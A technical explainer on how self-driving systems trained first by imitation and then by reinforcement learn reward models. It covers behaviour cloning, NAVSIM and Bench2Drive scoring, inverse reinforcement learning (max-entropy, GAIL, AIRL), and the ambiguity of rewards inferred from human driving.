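# Learned Reward Models for Self-Driving Agents Trained by Imitation and Then Reinforcement

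## What an imitation-then-reinforcement pipeline is and where the learned reward fits

An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn camera images, a navigation command and the car's own speed into a plan for the next few seconds. Developers often train that network in two rounds. The first is imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy recordings of competent driving. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the network proposes its own plans, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training" for any refinement after the imitation round and surveys dozens of systems that have it.

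The scoring function is called the reward. Engineers can write it as a formula or train a second network, called a reward model, to produce the score. They hope this model will learn an expert's sense of good driving that no formula captures. Whether it does depends on the labels in its training data, and a system's name doesn't reliably indicate what those labels are.

### A merge, and the vocabulary for it

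A car is on a motorway slip road, and its lane ends in two hundred metres. It has to match the speed of a lorry and the van behind it in the next lane, and move into the gap between them without making the van brake hard.

The *state* is everything in this scene that affects what happens next: the positions and speeds of the three vehicles, the road surface, and the point where the lane ends. The car's sensors give it only an observation of the state. An *action* can be a control command, such as a steering angle and an acceleration for the next tenth of a second. Many recent planners instead output a whole *trajectory*, a list of future positions and headings. The *policy*, written π, maps the observation to an action or a trajectory, often by giving each option a probability. Running the policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions.

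A *reward* r_t is a number for step t of the rollout, and the *return* adds the rewards up:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

*RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses this standard form. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a collision four seconds away counts about two-thirds as much as one now. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount and the rule that produces the next state. *World-Env* (2025) gives the formal definition.

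### Behaviour cloning, and how small errors grow

The simplest imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Given N recorded observations o_i, each with the driver's action or trajectory y_i, training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where L measures the mismatch. For a planner that puts out positions, L is a distance between the planned path and the human one. For a policy that gives probabilities, minimising L usually means maximising the log-probability of what the driver did.

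Distance from the human path is a crude measure of driving quality. A plan that runs half a metre to the left of that path gets the same penalty as one half a metre to the right, even if there is a van on the left. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can also be equally far from the demonstration when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

The larger problem is that the loss averages only over states that the human driver reached. If the policy starts its merge half a second late, the car ends up beside the van instead of ahead of it. Careful drivers were rarely in that position, so the recordings contain almost no examples to copy. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong and to take the car even further from the recorded states. This process is called compounding error, and the mismatch between training states and driving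 states that causes it is called covariate shift.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps. The bound is quadratic because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each, and the policy can then make mistakes at all the remaining steps, of which there are up to T. An eight-second merge at ten decisions a second has T = 80. If ε is 0.001, the bound allows 6.4 expected mistakes per merge, compared with 0.08 if mistakes stayed isolated.

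That is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues also show when the extra cost is smaller. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over again afterwards, and the policy has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most uTε. u is small for a car that drifts a little within its lane, because any competent driver can steer back, but not for a car that has missed the gap with forty metres of slip road left. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims directly for a low ε. The policy drives, an expert labels the states it reached with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who can say what to do in states the expert would have avoided. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm beats the quadratic growth, even if it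 may query the expert.

These results count each action as right or wrong, which suits board games better than steering, because a learned steering angle almost never equals the human one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. This result, too, is about hard cases. In their experiments, policies drifted much less when they committed to several actions at a time or generated actions by diffusion (starting from random noise and refining it step by step). Many current driving planners do one or both. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

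Their theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, as long as the learner gets no further interaction with the environment. Inferring a reward therefore does not correct the drift by itself, and the policy also has to train by interacting with the environment.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning changes the states in which training happens. Its objective is to maximise the expected return over rollouts τ that the policy itself produced:

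$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

During reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the consequences of its own actions. If it merges late and ends up beside the van, that situation becomes training data, and the ways out that end well get a higher return than those that don't.

In exchange, reinforcement gives up the recorded answers that imitation learns from. No recording covers the position beside the van, so the reward has to supply all the guidance. Part of that reward is easy to write, such as penalties for collisions and for running out of road. It is harder to specify how close to the van's bumper is too close, or whether letting this gap go and waiting for the next one is prudent or the kind of timid driving that causes accidents on slip roads. Yang and colleagues write that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well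 timed. Someone also has to decide how much safety margin a saved second is worth.

Some systems account for only limited consequences of the car's actions. They use a benchmark's formula as the reward and apply it to a plan of a few seconds, while the surrounding traffic replays a recording, so a nearby van cannot brake in response to the car.

### The three stages

A pipeline with a learned reward first trains the policy by imitation, then trains a reward model, then optimises the policy against that model. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) combines all three stages in one system. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, in which a language model that can process images contributes to the plan.

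In the imitation stage, the policy learns to reproduce recorded trajectories. In the second stage, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict eight numbers from camera images and a candidate trajectory. These numbers measure things such as collision, progress and lane keeping, and the training targets are the values a simulator computed for the same trajectory. In the last stage, the policy samples trajectories, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO makes the better ones more probable. Many systems add a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the policy from the imitation stage.

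In the merge example, imitation produces a policy that proposes several plausible ways into the gap, some of them too late. The reward model ranks these proposals, and optimisation makes the late ones less common. Jiang and colleagues favour a learned reward model because querying a network takes less computation than rendering sensor images and simulating physics at every update. Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs.

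### Where the labels come from

A reward model can learn from demonstrations alone, without human ratings. The only label is that a human drove this way, so the method has to find a reward under which the recorded merge is better, or more likely, than the other merges the driver could have made. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, and so does generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish human driving from the policy's and rewards the policy for driving that the network classifies as human. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, treat both as imitation learning and note that demonstrations are costly, noisy and sometimes show bad driving.

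Expert judgements carry different information, because the person evaluates driving instead of producing it. An expert may pick the better of two merges, score a merge out of ten, or sit in the car and take over the steering. DriveCritic, a system in the survey by Yang and colleagues, trains an evaluator on pairwise human preferences. The survey also lists rewards derived from passengers' physiological signals and from EEG recordings of brain activity, which are judgements only in a loose sense.

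Another kind of reward model copies a rule-based score. A program computes the score from fixed formulas, and a network learns to predict it. IRL-VLA is of this kind, despite the "inverse reinforcement learning" in its name. A simulator computed all its labels, which are sub-scores of EPDMS, the rule-based score of the NAVSIM benchmark. **The only human judgement in such a reward model comes from whoever wrote the rules.** The model can be faster than the formula, and it can work from camera images where the formula needs the exact position of every vehicle. But it cannot learn that a merge was rude if the formula has no term for rudeness.

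The published categories do not help much in identifying whose judgments a reward model reproduces. Yang and colleagues group DriveCritic and IRL-VLA together as "learned reward models", which accurately describes only the method.

### How researchers test the result

Open-loop testing compares the policy's output with a fixed recording. Closed-loop testing lets the policy drive, so its actions determine what it encounters next. Only closed-loop testing can reveal compounding error.

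nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving with its own simulator, offers both. Its open-loop score measures distance and heading error against the human path. Its closed-loop score comes from simulated runs, 15 seconds long in the standard setting, with collisions, progress and comfort among the ingredients. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or follow a simple car-following rule. nuPlan's simulator gives the planner the true positions of everything and a map, with no camera images.

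NAVSIM, which reuses nuPlan's recordings, sits between the two kinds of test. The policy gets real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulator then moves the car along it while the other traffic replays the recording. The benchmark's founding paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), defines the PDM score, or PDMS, as penalties multiplied by a weighted average:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

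The extended version, EPDMS, multiplies four penalties instead of two and takes a weighted average of five terms, with weights that sum to 16. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) gives its current form, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the added terms.

| Sub-score | Role | Values | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | penalty | 0, ½, 1 | the car causes no crash |
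| Drivable area (DAC) | penalty | 0, 1 | the car stays on the road surface |
| Driving direction (DDC) | penalty, EPDMS only | 0, ½, 1 | no driving against traffic |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | penalty, EPDMS only | 0, 1 | no running a red light |
| Ego progress (EP) | weight 5 | 0 to 1 | distance gained, relative to a rule-based planner |
| Time to collision (TTC) | weight 5 | 0, 1 | enough margin if everyone holds speed and heading |
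| Comfort (C; HC in EPDMS) | weight 2 | 0, 1 | acceleration and jerk within limits |
| Lane keeping (LK) | weight 2, EPDMS only | 0, 1 | no long stretch far from the lane centre |
| Extended comfort (EC) | weight 2, EPDMS only | 0, 1 | successive plans agree with each other |

Under the PDMS formula, a clean merge with full progress scores 1, and hitting the van scores 0. A merge that makes full progress but breaks the time-to-collision margin scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that hangs back and makes a fifth of the possible progress, with everything else in order, scores 8/12, or 0.67. PDMS therefore ranks hesitation above a tight merge. That ranking may well be right, but it depends on the weights people chose for the formula.

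On *navtest*, the standard *NAVSIM* test split of about 12,000 scenes, the recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, and a car that just holds its speed and heading scores 20.6. The humans lose nearly all of their points on progress, where they score 87.5 because progress is measured against the distance a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely have covered. Beating the human score therefore need not mean driving better in a human's judgment. The best policies now score about as high as the humans. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its policy and 89.1 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

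EPDMS figures need more care. The formula ignores a violation if the human driver also committed it in the same scene, for instance by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This is one of the few places where human behaviour directly affects the score, and it can only excuse violations. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that some published values predate a fix to this filter. The test also has single-stage and two-stage forms. The two-stage form adds artificial camera views from positions near where the human driver ended up after four seconds, gives most weight to those closest to the policy's own endpoint, and multiplies the results of the two stages. In the survey table by Yang and colleagues, the policy EponaV2 scores 88.9 on the ordinary NAVSIM v2 test and 52.0 on *navhard*, the harder two-stage split.

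Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. Each of its 220 routes is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) explains that the success rate counts only routes with a perfect score, and that the policies have already seen the test towns in training. The demonstrations used to train these policies often come from driving programs rather than humans. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) names two such programs, Think2Drive and PDM-Lite, as the usual experts.

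Bench2Drive also reports success rates for five skills, including merging. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that three earlier policies succeeded on 27 to 29 percent of merging routes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that MindDrive, a more recent policy, succeeded on 32.89 percent of merging routes and 75.56 percent of overtaking routes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, matched published results across benchmarks to test how well open-loop results predict closed-loop ones. Distance from the human path had no significant rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score (−0.36, seven methods). PDMS correlated strongly with that score (0.90), but over only eight methods, some of which changed order between the two rankings. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute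 to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation does not fit their data well, because they say the scores come from a protocol that reports speed separately and excludes those penalties.

The survey table by Yang and colleagues includes a starker case. EvaDrive scores 94.9 on PDMS, slightly above the human recordings, but succeeds on only 40.45 percent of Bench2Drive routes. This gap is large, but it can't be attributed to the score alone because configurations and training data can differ between the two benchmarks.

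## Inferring a reward from recorded human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recordings of human driving alone. Abbeel and Ng (2004) applied it to highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Although they could drive competently themselves, they did not believe they could confidently say how much weight a reward should give to speed, following distance and other factors. They add that, in practice, engineers tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

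### Matching features on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state, such as 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise. With features φ(s) and weights w, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s): multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

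$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\Big]$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the human's, its return is within ε of the human's for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A learner can therefore drive about as well as the human, as measured by the human's own reward, without recovering the true weights.

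The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds, starting from an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the human outscores every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights by reinforcement learning, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the human a margin above ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each trip, then matches the human to within ε. A person can also inspect the collected policies and choose one.

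Abbeel and Ng tried inferring a reward from human driving in a small highway simulator. The car drives at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features describe its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and those drives were the labels.

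Judged by eye, the learned policies copied all five driving styles. There was no true reward to score them against, and Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. The learned weights also mostly make sense. For a "nice" driver who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the weights were −0.077 for collisions and +0.032 for the right lane. For a "nasty" driver who hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, the weights were +0.813 for the middle lane and only +0.009 for collisions.

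These weights are by-products, though. They separate the human from the policies found in earlier rounds, and Abbeel and Ng say they need not be the driver's real reward. The guarantee covers only the policy, so it is not enough for a pipeline that keeps the reward and optimises some other policy against it.

### The maximum-entropy version

Feature matching also leaves a choice open. Many policies have the same feature expectations, and if the human drives imperfectly, often only a mixture of policies can match them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice with a principle from statistics. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the human's features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preferences beyond those the matching requires. When actions have predictable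 results, that distribution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\tau'})$$

Here f_τ is the vector of feature totals for trajectory τ, θ is the vector of weights, and θ · f_τ is the trajectory's reward. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this model, drivers fairly often do slightly worse than their best but rarely do much worse.

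Training looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectory most probable. Its log-probability is

$$\log P(\tau_H) = \theta \cdot f_H - \log \sum_{\tau} \exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is f_H, the human's features. The derivative of the second is the sum of exp(θ · f_τ) f_τ divided by the sum of exp(θ · f_τ), and that is just the average of the features under the model's own probabilities. So the gradient is

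$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau_H) = f_H - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f_\tau$$

or the human's features minus the model's expected features. It reaches zero when the two match, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition again, now with a single distribution attached to it.

The merge from the slip road illustrates one gradient step. Each trajectory has two features, progress and closeness to other cars. The human slots into the gap behind the lorry (A), but could have accelerated and squeezed in with little room (B) or hung back and waited (C). At zero weights all three are equally likely, so the expected features are (0.70, 0.23). The gradient is the human's features minus the expected ones, (0.8, 0.1) − (0.70, 0.23), or about (+0.10, −0.13). With a step size of 10, the new weights are (1.0, −1.33), which reward progress and penalize closeness.

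| Trajectory | Progress | Closeness | Probability before | Reward after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the human's | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| B, squeezes in | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| C, hangs back | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B makes the most progress and C leaves the most room, but A now has the highest reward because it does reasonably well on both. Nobody had to specify the relative weights of progress and room.

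If this scene were the whole dataset, the weights would keep growing forever, since larger weights in the right direction always make A slightly more probable. With thousands of scenes, the growth stops because no single reward ranks the human's choice first every time. Developers can also limit the growth by adding a penalty on large weights.

### Replacing every possible trajectory with a few dozen

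The main practical difficulty, which the three-way merge does not show, is computing Z, because it sums over every trajectory the car could have driven. With ten decisions a second and five possible actions at each, an eight-second merge has 5⁸⁰ trajectories, or about 10⁵⁶. With continuous steering, there are infinitely many.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided this problem because they were modeling route choice in Pittsburgh, where each state is a road segment. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip and keeps one running total per segment for all the ways onward, so it never lists the routes separately. The network had more than 300,000 segments, which a computer can handle. The data were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route,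 compared with 72.4 percent for a model that picked the fastest route.

A merging car has no such list of states, because its position and speed and those of its neighbours vary continuously. Driving systems therefore generate a limited set of candidate trajectories for each scene and sum over those. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to real driving data and reports more accurate predictions and faster convergence than other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. However, the reward is trained only to distinguish the human's choice from the generated candidates. If the generator never proposes a swerve, the reward gets no training signal to score swerving badly.

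Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) show in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how much the candidate trajectories matter. Their labels are the paths of ordinary drivers on 640 metres of US Highway 101, recorded over fifteen minutes one morning. For each five-second scene, they generate smooth curves towards up to eleven target speeds and up to three lanes, which gives about 30 candidates. The reward is a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerk, closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the manoeuvre forces on other drivers. The last term measures courtesy, which PDMS does not.

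They fitted a separate reward for each of 100 drivers, and one shared reward from 150 trajectories by 20 drivers. To test a reward, they took the three candidate trajectories it made most probable and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position.

| Model | Mean error at five seconds |
|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m |
| Shared reward | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
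| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favors the learned rewards because they are scored on the best of three guesses, while the other two models produce only one. The personal rewards also benefit from overlap between the training and test data. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on the highway into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap, and chose the test pieces at random. A typical test piece therefore shares most of its seconds with a piece used in training.

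Their comparisons between versions of the method are more informative, since all versions have the same advantages. Without the courtesy feature, the shared reward's error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. It rose to 3.17 metres when the surrounding cars replayed their recordings instead of braking for the candidate, even though the fit to the training data improved slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a replayed van can't yield, so a candidate that pulls out in front of it looks like a crash, and the model rules out an option the real driver had.

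### A learned reward on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea on public roads. Its system, DriveIRL, learned from about 556 hours of driving by skilled drivers in Las Vegas, part of the nuPlan dataset. At each moment it generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the planned route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written filter then removes the dangerous ones. It checks whether the car could follow the candidate for one second, then brake firmly, and still keep 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead if the other vehicles brake hard.

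A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining candidates. Its inputs are hand-designed features, such as time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, jerk, and speed relative to the speed limit, but the network learns how to combine them. Training uses the maximum-entropy probability over the candidates. Phan-Minh and colleagues multiply each scene's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This keeps easy scenes from dominating the training, since almost 90 percent of the scenes show a car driving straight and 29 percent show a stopped one.

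The training label is the candidate nearest to the human's path among those that pass the safety filter, so a hand-written rule affects the labels even though the reward comes from demonstrations alone. In tests on 1,000 scenes, using the human's exact path as the label lowered the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.553, presumably because a real path looks different from any generated one and the network can learn to spot the difference. Allowing unsafe candidates to serve as labels raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.036.

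In each of 3,000 test scenes, the system drove for ten seconds while the other traffic followed its recorded motion. Using the learned reward without the filter at driving time, the system had a collision rate of 0.003, compared with 0.005 for the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. With the filter, the rate was 0.001. The system with the learned reward also stayed about twice as close to the human's path as the formula did, but the formula gave a smoother ride, with a comfort score of 0.898 against 0.830.

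On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver stepped in twice for undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover happened where the test rules required one, such as in construction zones. These drives show that the method can run in heavy traffic, but about 20 miles is too little to show much about its safety. Because Phan-Minh and colleagues had removed lane changes from the data, DriveIRL learned when to brake and how closely to follow, but nothing about whether to move into a gap in another lane.

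DriveIRL and the highway model both generate candidates and use their learned rewards to pick the best one, rather than to train a policy. Huang and colleagues say that their reward is tailored to this use, and that whether it would work in ordinary reinforcement learning needs further study. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) had earlier both inferred a reward and trained a policy on it, in simulation. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, they report that the simulated car drove without collisions and changed lanes in a human-like way after a few rounds of learning.

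### Learning the reward and the policy together

In the older algorithms, every change to the reward means training a policy again. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this by improving both a little at a time. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives, and the algorithm collects pairs of states and actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator D(s, a), trains as a classifier. Its output should be near 1 for the policy's pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
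3. The policy takes one reinforcement-learning step with log D(s, a) as its cost, which moves it towards pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

If the policy squeezes in front of vans three times as often as the expert does, the ideal discriminator scores that behaviour 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If it waits for the next gap a third as often as the expert, waiting scores 0.25. Waiting therefore carries a smaller penalty, and the policy shifts towards it.

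Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching how often the expert visits each state-action pair. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is the special case in which the cost must be a weighted sum of fixed features. GAIL drops that restriction, so nobody has to design features, and it measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

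The policy also trains in states it reaches itself. Without this interaction, inverse reinforcement learning can drift as badly as behaviour cloning, by the theorem of Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie. However, GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as it had taken to train the experts from a known reward. To save time, Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a behaviour-cloned policy, as an imitation-then-reinforcement pipeline does.

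The tests of GAIL covered nine physics tasks, such as simulated walking. The experts were policies trained on known rewards, and the tests used no human data. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, although behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a reaching task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) still teaches GAIL as one of three foundational methods for training policies by imitation, alongside behaviour cloning and DAgger.

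The discriminator is much less useful as a source of rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, explains that once the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Squeezing in and waiting then earn the same reward, and a new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing. Stopping earlier doesn't really help, because a discriminator from the middle of training separates the expert from the policy it was facing at the time. If that policy had already stopped running red lights, the discriminator was no longer getting examples of that behavior, and nothing in its current training kept the penalty in place.

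### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the contest between policy and discriminator but build the discriminator differently. In their method, AIRL, its output is high for the expert's behaviour (the reverse of GAIL's convention) and has the form

$$D = \frac{\exp f}{\exp f + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which works out to f − log π(a | s). At convergence D is 0.5 here too. But that now means exp f = π(a | s), so f has not gone flat. If the expert takes the gap nine times in ten, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for taking it and log 0.1 = −2.30 for waiting.

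On its own, this f is only the expert's policy written as a logarithm. Training on it encourages mimicry of what the expert did in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned parts:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The state after the action is s′. The reward to keep is g, and the terms in h form a shaping term, which accounts for how promising each state is. Drawing level with a gap, for example, matters only because a completed merge usually follows. A single learned function would reward the car for drawing level, but a separate h can account for that value and leave g to represent what the driver wanted.

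Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to an added constant if actions have fully predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states connect to each other in a suitable way. Their experts were again trained policies. AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and far better when its dynamics changed.

Traffic does not meet those conditions. Other drivers are unpredictable. Comfort depends on how the car accelerates and steers, so it is a property of the state only if the state includes acceleration and jerk. The proof is a reason to try AIRL on driving, as researchers have since done in a controlled test on nuPlan, but it does not guarantee that g is what the driver wanted.

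### Many rewards explain the same driving

The conditions are needed because driving data alone do not determine a reward, a problem that affects every method in this family. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and that set always includes useless ones. Ziebart and colleagues give the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every way of driving optimal, including the human's.

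The maximum-entropy model rules out that example, because a constant reward makes all trajectories equally likely and so fits any consistent driver badly. Other ambiguities remain, and only some of them are harmless to a policy trained on the reward.

| Change to the reward | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|
| Replace it with a constant | Lost, because every policy ties |
| Multiply it by a positive number | None, because all returns scale together |
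| Add a constant to every step, when all rollouts are equally long | None, because all returns shift equally |
| Add a constant to every step, when rollouts can end early | Can change, because longer rollouts collect more of it |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state | None over a complete rollout |
| Add an amount that depends only on the scene | Can change, if the policy's choices affect which scenes come next |

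The fourth row matters for cars because simulators often end a rollout at a crash. If the added constant is negative enough, crashing early gives a higher total reward than continuing to drive.

The fifth row is potential-based shaping, and AIRL's h has the same form. It leaves the best policy alone because the additions cancel. Over T steps, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only

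$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every option starts from the same state, and γ^T is close to zero over a long enough rollout. Fu and colleagues cite a proof that no other kind of change is safe in every environment.

The cancellation can fail in two ways that matter for driving. First, the plan may be too short for γ^T to become small. With the discount used earlier (γ = 0.99), γ^T is still 0.67 after four seconds. Suppose Φ is 1 in the target lane and 0 on the slip road. A four-second plan that ends in the target lane then gains 0.67 over one that waits, although the term would make no difference over the whole drive.

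Fu and colleagues point out that if the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, it has to encode the usual result of each action during training. On a wet road, the same braking leads to a different next state s′, so the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the policy that was best before may not be best now.

The last row of the table concerns systems that rank candidates, such as DriveIRL. Adding 5 to the reward of every candidate in one scene does not change their probabilities, because the factor exp(5) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The data therefore provide no information about whether one scene is better to be in than another. This doesn't matter for a system that only picks the best candidate in each scene, but a reinforcement-learning policy adds up rewards over many scenes and influences which ones it reaches. If the network happens to score everything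 higher in slow traffic, the policy is rewarded for getting into slow traffic. The features and the architecture limit how freely such offsets can vary, but the training objective does not. This is one reason for the doubt that Huang and colleagues raise about using their reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

A different kind of ambiguity arises when features are correlated in the recordings. If drivers always slow down near other cars, a penalty on closeness and a penalty on speed near other cars may explain the data equally well, but the two rewards can score a new scene very differently.

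### When the recorded drivers are wrong

All of this assumes that the human was driving well, or at least trying to. Ziebart and colleagues explain that earlier methods had trouble with imperfect drivers because they looked for a reward under which the human's driving scores clearly higher than every alternative, and such a reward may not exist. The maximum-entropy model handles imperfect drivers better because it doesn't require their driving to be optimal.

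In the merge example, if one driver squeezes in with B for every nine who choose A, the best-fitting reward makes A nine times as likely as B, so A's reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. A policy that always takes the option with the highest reward would never squeeze in, so it would drive better than the people it learned from. A behaviour-cloned policy would reproduce their mistake one time in ten. So would a policy that, like the model, samples actions in proportion to exp(reward). Avoiding such mistakes is a good reason to learn a reward instead of copying actions.

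But this depends on good drivers being in the majority. If six in ten drivers squeeze in, B gets the higher reward, and the same optimisation makes the policy squeeze in every time. The policy could plausibly learn tailgating and driving slightly over the limit in the same way. The model treats mistakes as random noise around a sound preference, so it can't distinguish a mistake that most drivers make from a preference.

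Inattention causes a similar problem. Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driver crashed into cars because the driving style called for ignoring them, and the inferred collision weight was close to zero. A driver who wanted to avoid those cars but failed to see them would have produced the same recording, so an algorithm could not distinguish the two from the recording alone.

Crashes pose the opposite problem, because ordinary recordings contain hardly any. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand, after finding that this matched human driving better than learning the weight did. Phan-Minh and colleagues use a safety filter rather than relying only on a reward learned from demonstrations. Their learned reward does help to avoid collisions, since removing its time-to-collision feature raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055.

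## Learning a reward from an expert's comparisons, ratings and takeovers

Expert judgements can supply the evidence about crashes that ordinary recordings lack, because experts can judge a crash on a screen without anyone having to cause one.

Judgements are also more informative than recordings about everyday driving. In the merge from the slip road, the driver slotted in behind the lorry (A), and inverse reinforcement learning treats that as evidence that A was better than squeezing in (B) or hanging back (C). The recording contains no direct evidence about whether B is better than C, or whether B is slightly rude or nearly fatal. If an expert rates A at 8 out of ten, B at 2 and C at 6, the ratings answer both questions and also show that the expert thinks A could have been better.

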